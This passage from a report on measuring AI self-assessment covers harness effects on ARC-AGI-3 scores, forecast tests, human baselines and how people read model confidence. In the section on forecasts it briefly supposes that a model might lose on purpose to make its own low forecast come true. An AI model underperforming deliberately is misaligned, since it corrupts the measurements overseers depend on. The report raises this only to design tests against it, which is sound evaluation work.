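A model playing one of these games may take hundreds of actions, and the harness determines what it can remember of them. The Standard harness keeps the notes the model chooses to write. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one action to the next and condenses the history when it gets too long.

OpenAI tested the effect of these two features on GPT-5.6 Sol in July. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again from a list of past moves and brief notes. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the history, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as much text.

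The official harness had partly acted as a no-memory control. The rise to 38.3% is good evidence that the model could learn from experience when it had access to that experience, and that the lower score reflected forgetting as well as limited ability.

GPT-6 Astra's results also support this. With its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter, compared with 62.7% at maximum effort under the Standard harness. Under that harness, it scored 35.2% with no reasoning but only 17.5% with low effort, possibly because a model with no hidden reasoning puts more of its thinking into its visible notes, which the harness keeps.

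Models have to be compared on the same harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with the adapter to GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% with the Standard harness. With the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement over Sol.

The foundation originally refused to use special harnesses for its official scores, because a harness can contain its designers' knowledge of the games. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper reports that a harness researchers had built around three public games raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one other game, but left the model at 0% on another. Its designers had evidently supplied a strategy that suited only some of the games.

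This objection is much weaker for the Provider Adapter. Keeping a model's reasoning and condensing its history are general features that give no advice about puzzles, and OpenAI uses both in its ordinary products. ARC Prize now publishes results for both harnesses. The adapter score is more relevant to someone who will use the system with those features, and the Standard score shows how well a model decides what to write down for itself.

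Neither harness fully excludes prior knowledge. Private games stop a developer from training on the exact puzzles but not on thousands of similar ones. The foundation suspects that this happened with its earlier benchmarks, because Gemini 3 correctly used the benchmarks' colour code in its reasoning although the prompt had not mentioned it. A model with such training would still have to work out each new game, but its training would already have covered the likely sorts of rule.

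### Whether forecasts improve with experience

A system that learns to play a game better should also change its estimate of how well it will do. In the contract experiment by Barkan, Black and Sourbut, Claude Sonnet 3.5 became more cautious with experience but no better at telling which contracts it could fulfil. With only nine contracts, it had little chance to discover which kinds of task it failed. Repeated games with a hidden rule would be a better test, because discovering the rule should improve both the system's play and its forecasts.

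Before each episode, the tester could ask the system how likely it is to score at least 60 points, as a probability, and show it the result afterwards. The table gives invented results for two systems that learn the game equally well.

| Episode | Reached 60 points | System A's average forecast | System B's average forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 70% | 70% |
| 2 | 40% | 70% | 45% |
| 3 | 60% | 70% | 55% |
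| 4 | 70% | 70% | 65% |
| 5 | 70% | 70% | 70% |

System A's overconfidence shrinks from 50 points to zero. If it gives 70% in every run, its expected Brier score improves from 0.41 to 0.21. But it has learned nothing about itself, because its forecast never changes and the gap closes only because its ability improves. System B lowers its forecast after the first episode and raises it again as it learns. By the second episode, its average forecast is only five points too high, compared with 30 for System A.

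The tester can expose System A by comparing each system's later forecasts with its first forecast repeated unchanged. A harder baseline would predict each result from the system's earlier scores in the same game. To beat that baseline, a system would need to use something those scores don't show, such as having worked out the rule in the last few moves of a lost episode.

A tester needs to calculate discrimination separately for each episode number, because pooling all five episodes could let a system get a good AUROC just by giving higher forecasts later in the series. Within the third episode, for example, the forecasts should be higher in runs where the system has found the rule than in runs where it has not.

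Changing the details of the game between episodes would make the test more informative. Sonnet 5 improved less than half as fast on Learn2Play Bench when the details changed. If its self-assessment were accurate, its forecasts would also rise more slowly in those games. The tester could also change the hidden rule without warning and count the failures before the forecasts fall.

Asking for a forecast could affect how the system plays. It might try harder to meet its forecast, or lose on purpose to make a low one come true. To prevent this, the tester can ask a copy of the system with the same memory for the forecast, and let the original play without seeing the question.

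The same copy could state how sure it is of each rule it has inferred. Agents like Frieder's already write such rules in files, and the game's author knows the real ones. Comparing the two would catch mistakes such as the Opus 5 run's belief that it could not make more valuable gems, which looks like an ordinary plateau in the scores. Someone still has to decide whether a rule in the agent's own words matches the one in the game, and the result will depend on how strictly they judge partial or oddly phrased answers.

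People also have to set the target score. If a system reaches it 95% of the time from the beginning, the system has almost nothing to learn about forecasting its own success. Several targets per game would help, but would not replace having more games. Twenty games with three trials each give 60 forecasts for each episode number. For a success rate near 50%, the standard error would be about 6 percentage points if all 60 results were independent, and about 11 points if the three trials of each game always had the same result.

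## People as a comparison group and as readers of confidence

So far, people have mostly judged whether a system was right. They can also take the same test as the system, to show how well a person would do, and they read the system's confidence when deciding whether to act on its answers.

### Placing a system among people

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, proposes a procedure for comparing AI systems with people. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a loose term for AI with the full range of human mental abilities.) The paper divides human thinking into ten abilities. One is metacognition, which includes estimating the chance that an answer is right, noticing errors, judging how well one has learned something and changing strategy after a mistake. Burnell and Kelly (2026), announcing a $200,000 contest for new tests,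 name metacognition among the five abilities that existing tests cover worst.

The tester gives the system several tasks for each ability, using questions that are not public. A large sample of adults then does the same tasks with the same instructions, answer format and tools. The sample should reflect the adult population, except that everyone in it should have finished upper secondary school. The tester then calculates the percentage of these people the system outperforms on each ability.

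The percentage of people a system outperforms is easy to understand, but measuring it takes a large sample and a long test. In a sample of 69, the top 1% is less than one person. Luck also spreads people's scores out on a short test. If everyone had a true accuracy of 70%, about a fifth of them would still score 80% or more on 25 questions by chance. A system that scored 80% would then outperform only about four-fifths of the sample, even though nobody's true accuracy is that high.

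### Choosing and paying the people

The right comparison group depends on what the tester wants to know. DeepMind's sample suits a claim about human abilities in general. Someone deciding whether a system should answer patients' questions needs to compare it with the nurses who answer them now, because a comparison with the public would mostly reflect the public's limited medical knowledge.

The tester also has to choose whether to compare the system with typical people or with the best. ARC-AGI-3 uses the median successful player and Learn2Play Bench highlights the best students, so "human level" means something different in each. Burnell and colleagues prefer the 99th percentile to the sample's highest score because the uncertainty of a maximum is hard to estimate.

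Pay affects how hard people try in a self-assessment test, and it can also affect the confidence they report. A bonus for each right answer encourages effort but gives people no reason to report their confidence honestly. A bonus based on the Brier score rewards honesty, at least for people who care only about their average winnings. Someone who dislikes risk can make the payment steadier by reporting confidence close to 50%.

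Few people are used to putting a percentage on their answers, so their first attempts may be less well calibrated than they could be with practice. In the experiment by Adams and Adams, feedback improved people's calibration.

It is hard to give people and an AI system equal access to tools. If the system can search the internet, people should be able to as well, but then a test of memory becomes a test of searching. Readers need to know which tools the tester allowed. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting AI evaluations, calls for the number of people, their qualifications, how the tester recruited them, their scores and the resources they could use.

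### How test conditions change the human score

Many benchmarks provide little of this information. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 101 papers that introduced visual question-answering benchmarks. Fifty-two gave no human result, and another 28 gave a human score without the number of people it was based on. Only one stated a time limit.

Kang and colleagues tested how much test conditions matter by having 100 people answer two-choice questions about images online. People were right 66.9% of the time when they saw the image for 80 milliseconds before reading the question, and 81.0% of the time when they read the question first and could look for as long as they liked. Of the 20 models tested, 13 beat the people who had only a glimpse, but only six beat the people who had the question first and unlimited time.

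One of the image sets, V\*, tests small details in large pictures. Its published human accuracy is 98.95%, but people in this experiment scored at most 60.6%, and guessing would give 50%. People and models were given the same pictures, but people saw them at a fixed size and could not zoom in, so some details may have been too small for them to see.

Kang and colleagues recommend showing the question first and setting no time limit, which is closest to how models take such tests. Similarly, if a model reasons at length before it states its confidence in a self-assessment test, people should have time to think before they state theirs.

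### Two tests taken by people and models

*MetaLoop*, by Petrova, Burden and Wynne, has seven tasks that cover noticing uncertainty, acting on it and learning from feedback. The researchers gave the tasks to 12 leading models and 460 people. A model's accuracy did not predict its metacognitive ability, and accurate models routinely approved their own errors. With only 12 models, though, a correlation has to reach nearly 0.6 to be distinguishable from chance, so the study could have missed a moderate one.

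Most of the models produced useful confidence estimates but did not act on them sensibly, and only one was both well calibrated and rational in its betting. People also had trouble acting on their confidence, but they were loss-averse, giving more weight to a possible loss than to an equal gain, while the models were overconfident. For example, a person who is 60% sure might refuse a bet that wins or loses one point, although it would gain 0.2 points on average. An overconfident model might accept the same bet when its real chance of winning was only 40%.

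People were clearly better only at noticing when a question needed clarification. This skill is useful in an assistant because a confident answer to the wrong question can waste a lot of work. But people also decide which questions in such a test are unclear, so the answer key may have favoured the human participants if they shared the test writers' sense of what a question leaves out.

*The Metacognitive Probe*, by Oliveira (2026), is smaller and more tentative. It tested eight models on five kinds of task, such as rating confidence in a numerical answer and finding a flaw in a chain of reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest score on one confidence task and the lowest on another. On the second, which had 12 factual questions, its stated confidence was 100% for 11 answers and 95% for the other, but the marking software accepted only eight. The software rejected at least one correct answer,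 a list of the three winners of the 1998 Nobel Prize in Physics, because the list included a middle initial.

The 69 people who took the test were unpaid volunteers, mostly recruited through LinkedIn, academic chat groups and direct contact with people who work in AI. Almost all (97%) had at least a bachelor's degree, and 88% used AI every day. Oliveira had expected more educated people to do better, but found no link, and dropped the idea that the test measures stages of human development. The sample was a poor test of that idea because almost everyone in it was highly educated.

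Oliveira describes the test as exploratory and "not a validated metacognition scale". The correlation between confidence and correctness was about 0.2 for people and ranged from 0.12 to 0.55 for the models. These figures can't show which group judges its own answers better, because the people answered fewer questions and the two groups' figures are different kinds of correlation.

### Why human level is a weak standard for calibration

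Lichtenstein and colleagues found that people were overconfident in most of the tasks they reviewed, so a system can match people in calibration and still be badly calibrated. Suppose the typical person's confidence on some test is 15 points too high and a system's is 12 points too high. The system is better calibrated than the typical person, but only about 78% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right. Doing better than people doesn't make its users any safer. Measuring a system's calibration doesn't require a human sample, because the target is fixed at a gap of zero between confidence and accuracy.

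The comparison can also be unfair when the same questions are much harder for one group, because of the hard-easy effect. If people get half of the questions right and a model gets 90% right, the model may look better calibrated only because the test was easier for it. A fairer design would use results from earlier questions to adjust the difficulty so that each person and each model is right about 70% of the time.

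Whether people or models are more overconfident also depends on the model. In *Generative AI as a metacognitive agent* (2024), people and models took a mock exam for professional coaches, and the models were generally less prone than the people to overconfidence on the harder tasks. But Claude 3 Opus was highly overconfident, while Llama 3 and Mistral Large were underconfident. Steyvers and Peters conclude from their review that people and models can look alike in metacognition, but that many differences remain.

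People are more useful as a comparison for discrimination, because nobody knows in advance how well right answers can be separated from wrong ones on a given test. If people as accurate as the system reach an AUROC of 0.80 and the system reaches 0.65, the system may be missing detectable signs of error.

A human sample can also show whether people and a system make the same mistakes. In the image experiment, each model correctly answered between 32 and 71 questions that most people got wrong, even when those people saw the question first and had unlimited time. When their mistakes differ like this, people and models can usefully check each other's work.

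### What readers think a model knows

Most chatbot users never see a confidence figure and judge from the text of a reply how likely it is to be right. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how well people do this. They had 301 people in the United States each read a model's answers to 40 questions, usually with an explanation, and estimate the probability that each answer was right.

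The researchers compared these estimates with the model's own confidence, which they calculated from its token probabilities and did not show to the participants. The table gives the results for the 122 people who saw the models' ordinary explanations.

| Model and questions | AUROC of model's confidence | AUROC of readers' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
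| GPT-4o mini, trivia | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The readers generally overestimated the models' accuracy and did only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. Those who rated their own knowledge of a subject highly did no better. The readers were not solely at fault, because nobody can detect doubt in a reply that shows no sign of it. The choice of questions may also have increased the overestimate. The researchers picked questions to cover low and high confidence about equally, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time, probably less often than the readers had reason to expect. The models are also old, and newer ones may express doubt differently.

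In a second experiment, the other 179 people saw replies that began with phrases such as "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Readers gave higher estimates when the phrase expressed more certainty. Longer explanations also made readers more confident, but no better at spotting wrong answers. A developer could therefore make a system look more reliable by making its explanations longer.

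The researchers then kept only the estimates for replies whose wording matched the model's confidence. These estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. But when people also had to answer the questions themselves, replies worded to match the model's confidence did not improve their accuracy. They gave the model's answer in 82% of cases. When they changed it, they were right 33% of the time, while the answers they rejected were right 39% of the time. Knowing that an answer is doubtful helps only if the reader can act on that doubt, for example by looking up the answer or asking an expert.

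Readers may also pay little attention to confidence when they do see it. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), an AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched to its answer. Explanations that pointed to specific evidence in the question increased appropriate switching by 12%.

### What "likely" means

When a system expresses its confidence in words, readers have to interpret them, and even official scales define the same word differently. According to *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, "likely" means 66% to 90% for the European Food Safety Authority, 66% to 100% for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and 60% to 90% for NATO.

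Individual readers vary much more. In *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, ten of 19 professional forecasters took "likely" to mean 50% or less when it described the chance of triggering an avalanche. One took it to mean that eight slopes in 100 would avalanche. They may have chosen low numbers because even a 10% chance of an avalanche seems high. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) reports that people read the same expression as a higher probability when the event is common or its consequences are severe. People may therefore read an expression differently in medical advice than in a test that uses trivia questions.

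Language models have learned roughly how people use these words. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models to assign a probability to each of 11 expressions and compared the results with averages from 20 studies of people. The models put the expressions in the same order as people did. The largest difference was for "possible", which averaged about 51% for the models and 37% for people. Some people take "possible" to mean a chance near zero and others a chance near 50%, so the human average falls between two different readings. The models also gave "unlikely" a higher probability than people did, so a reader may underestimate a risk that a model calls unlikely.

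But a model can define a word correctly and still use it for answers that don't warrant it. In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected people's interpretations of 115 expressions and used them to convert the wording of two models' answers into numbers. These numbers separated right answers from wrong ones better than chance in seven of eight tests, and worse than chance in the eighth, which tested GPT-4o on school mathematics. The researchers then gave each expression a new value based on how often a model was right when using it, which made the wording a better guide to errors.

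This kind of correction helps a program that reads the replies, but it can hide a problem for people. Suppose a system says "likely" about 100 answers and 50 of them are right. A tester who converts "likely" to 50% will find the system perfectly calibrated, but someone who reads "likely" as 70% will still trust it too much. To find out whether the system misleads people, the tester has to ask them what probability they took each reply to mean, then score their estimates against the outcomes.

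Putting a number beside the probability word is the simplest improvement. *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes* reports an experiment with 1,202 people in which readers' interpretations agreed better when the text gave numerical ranges, alone or with words. A separate table of definitions helps less. *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* reports that giving readers one only slightly reduced the mismatch between their interpretations and the official meanings.

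### Learning to read a system's confidence

Readers can also misunderstand confidence given as a number. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) showed 200 people an AI's answer to a visual puzzle and the AI's confidence in that answer, then asked whether the answer was right. The puzzle was impossible to solve by eye, so people had to rely on the confidence figure. After each of 50 trials, they learned whether the AI was right. The AI was right half the time in every condition, but its confidence followed a different pattern in each.

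| AI's confidence | Correct judgements, first ten trials | Correct judgements, last ten trials |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Higher when wrong | 42% | 69% |

The researchers estimate that people initially took a stated confidence of 50% to mean that the AI was right about 65% of the time, so even a perfectly calibrated 50% would have misled them. With experience, they learned to correct for confidence that was consistently too high or too low. The reversed pattern was much harder to correct for, and 44% of the people who saw it were still right no more than 60% of the time in the last 20 trials.

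These results support treating discrimination as more important than calibration for regular users, who can learn to adjust for a consistent bias. But the experiment made learning unusually easy, because people got feedback after every answer and the confidence figures separated right answers from wrong ones so well that an ideal judge would have been correct 97% of the time. Chatbot users often don't find out whether an answer was right, and a new version of the model can make what they learned outdated.

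### Who chooses the acceptable error rate

Someone who uses a system's confidence to decide which answers to check needs a cutoff. Oliveira gives the example of a company that sends an answer to a human reviewer whenever the stated confidence is below 80%. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, this rule would have caught none of the wrong answers to the 12 factual questions. Flash gave 100% confidence for every wrong answer, so no other cutoff would have separated those answers from most of its right answers either.

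With a more informative system, the best cutoff depends on costs. If a check costs *c* and always catches a mistake, and an unnoticed mistake costs *L*, it is cheaper to accept an answer without checking when its chance of being right is above:

1 − *c* / *L*

If a check costs $5 and a mistake costs $40, the cutoff is 87.5%. If a mistake costs $1,000, it is 99.5%.

The rule depends on the true chance that an answer is right, so applying it to poorly calibrated confidence can be expensive. In the running example, the system gave 90% confidence on 60 answers. With a cutoff of 87.5%, a manager would accept them all, expecting six mistakes costing $240 in total, which is less than the $300 needed to check all 60 answers. But 12 of the answers were wrong, so the mistakes would cost $480.

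A benchmark can help by publishing the number of errors at each confidence cutoff. In the example, accepting only the answers given at 90% confidence lets 12 errors through and leaves 40 answers to check, while accepting everything lets 32 through. The results can't show which is better, because they record whether each answer was right but not how much harm a mistake does or who suffers it, so a wrong opening time and a wrong drug dose each count as one error.

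The people responsible for the consequences should choose the cutoff, and those whom mistakes would harm should have a say in it. A company that pays for the checks has a reason to prefer a low cutoff if the mistakes mainly harm its customers. Records of past decisions can't settle the choice, because they might show that a clinic's staff accepted a 2% error rate but not whether its patients would have agreed to it.
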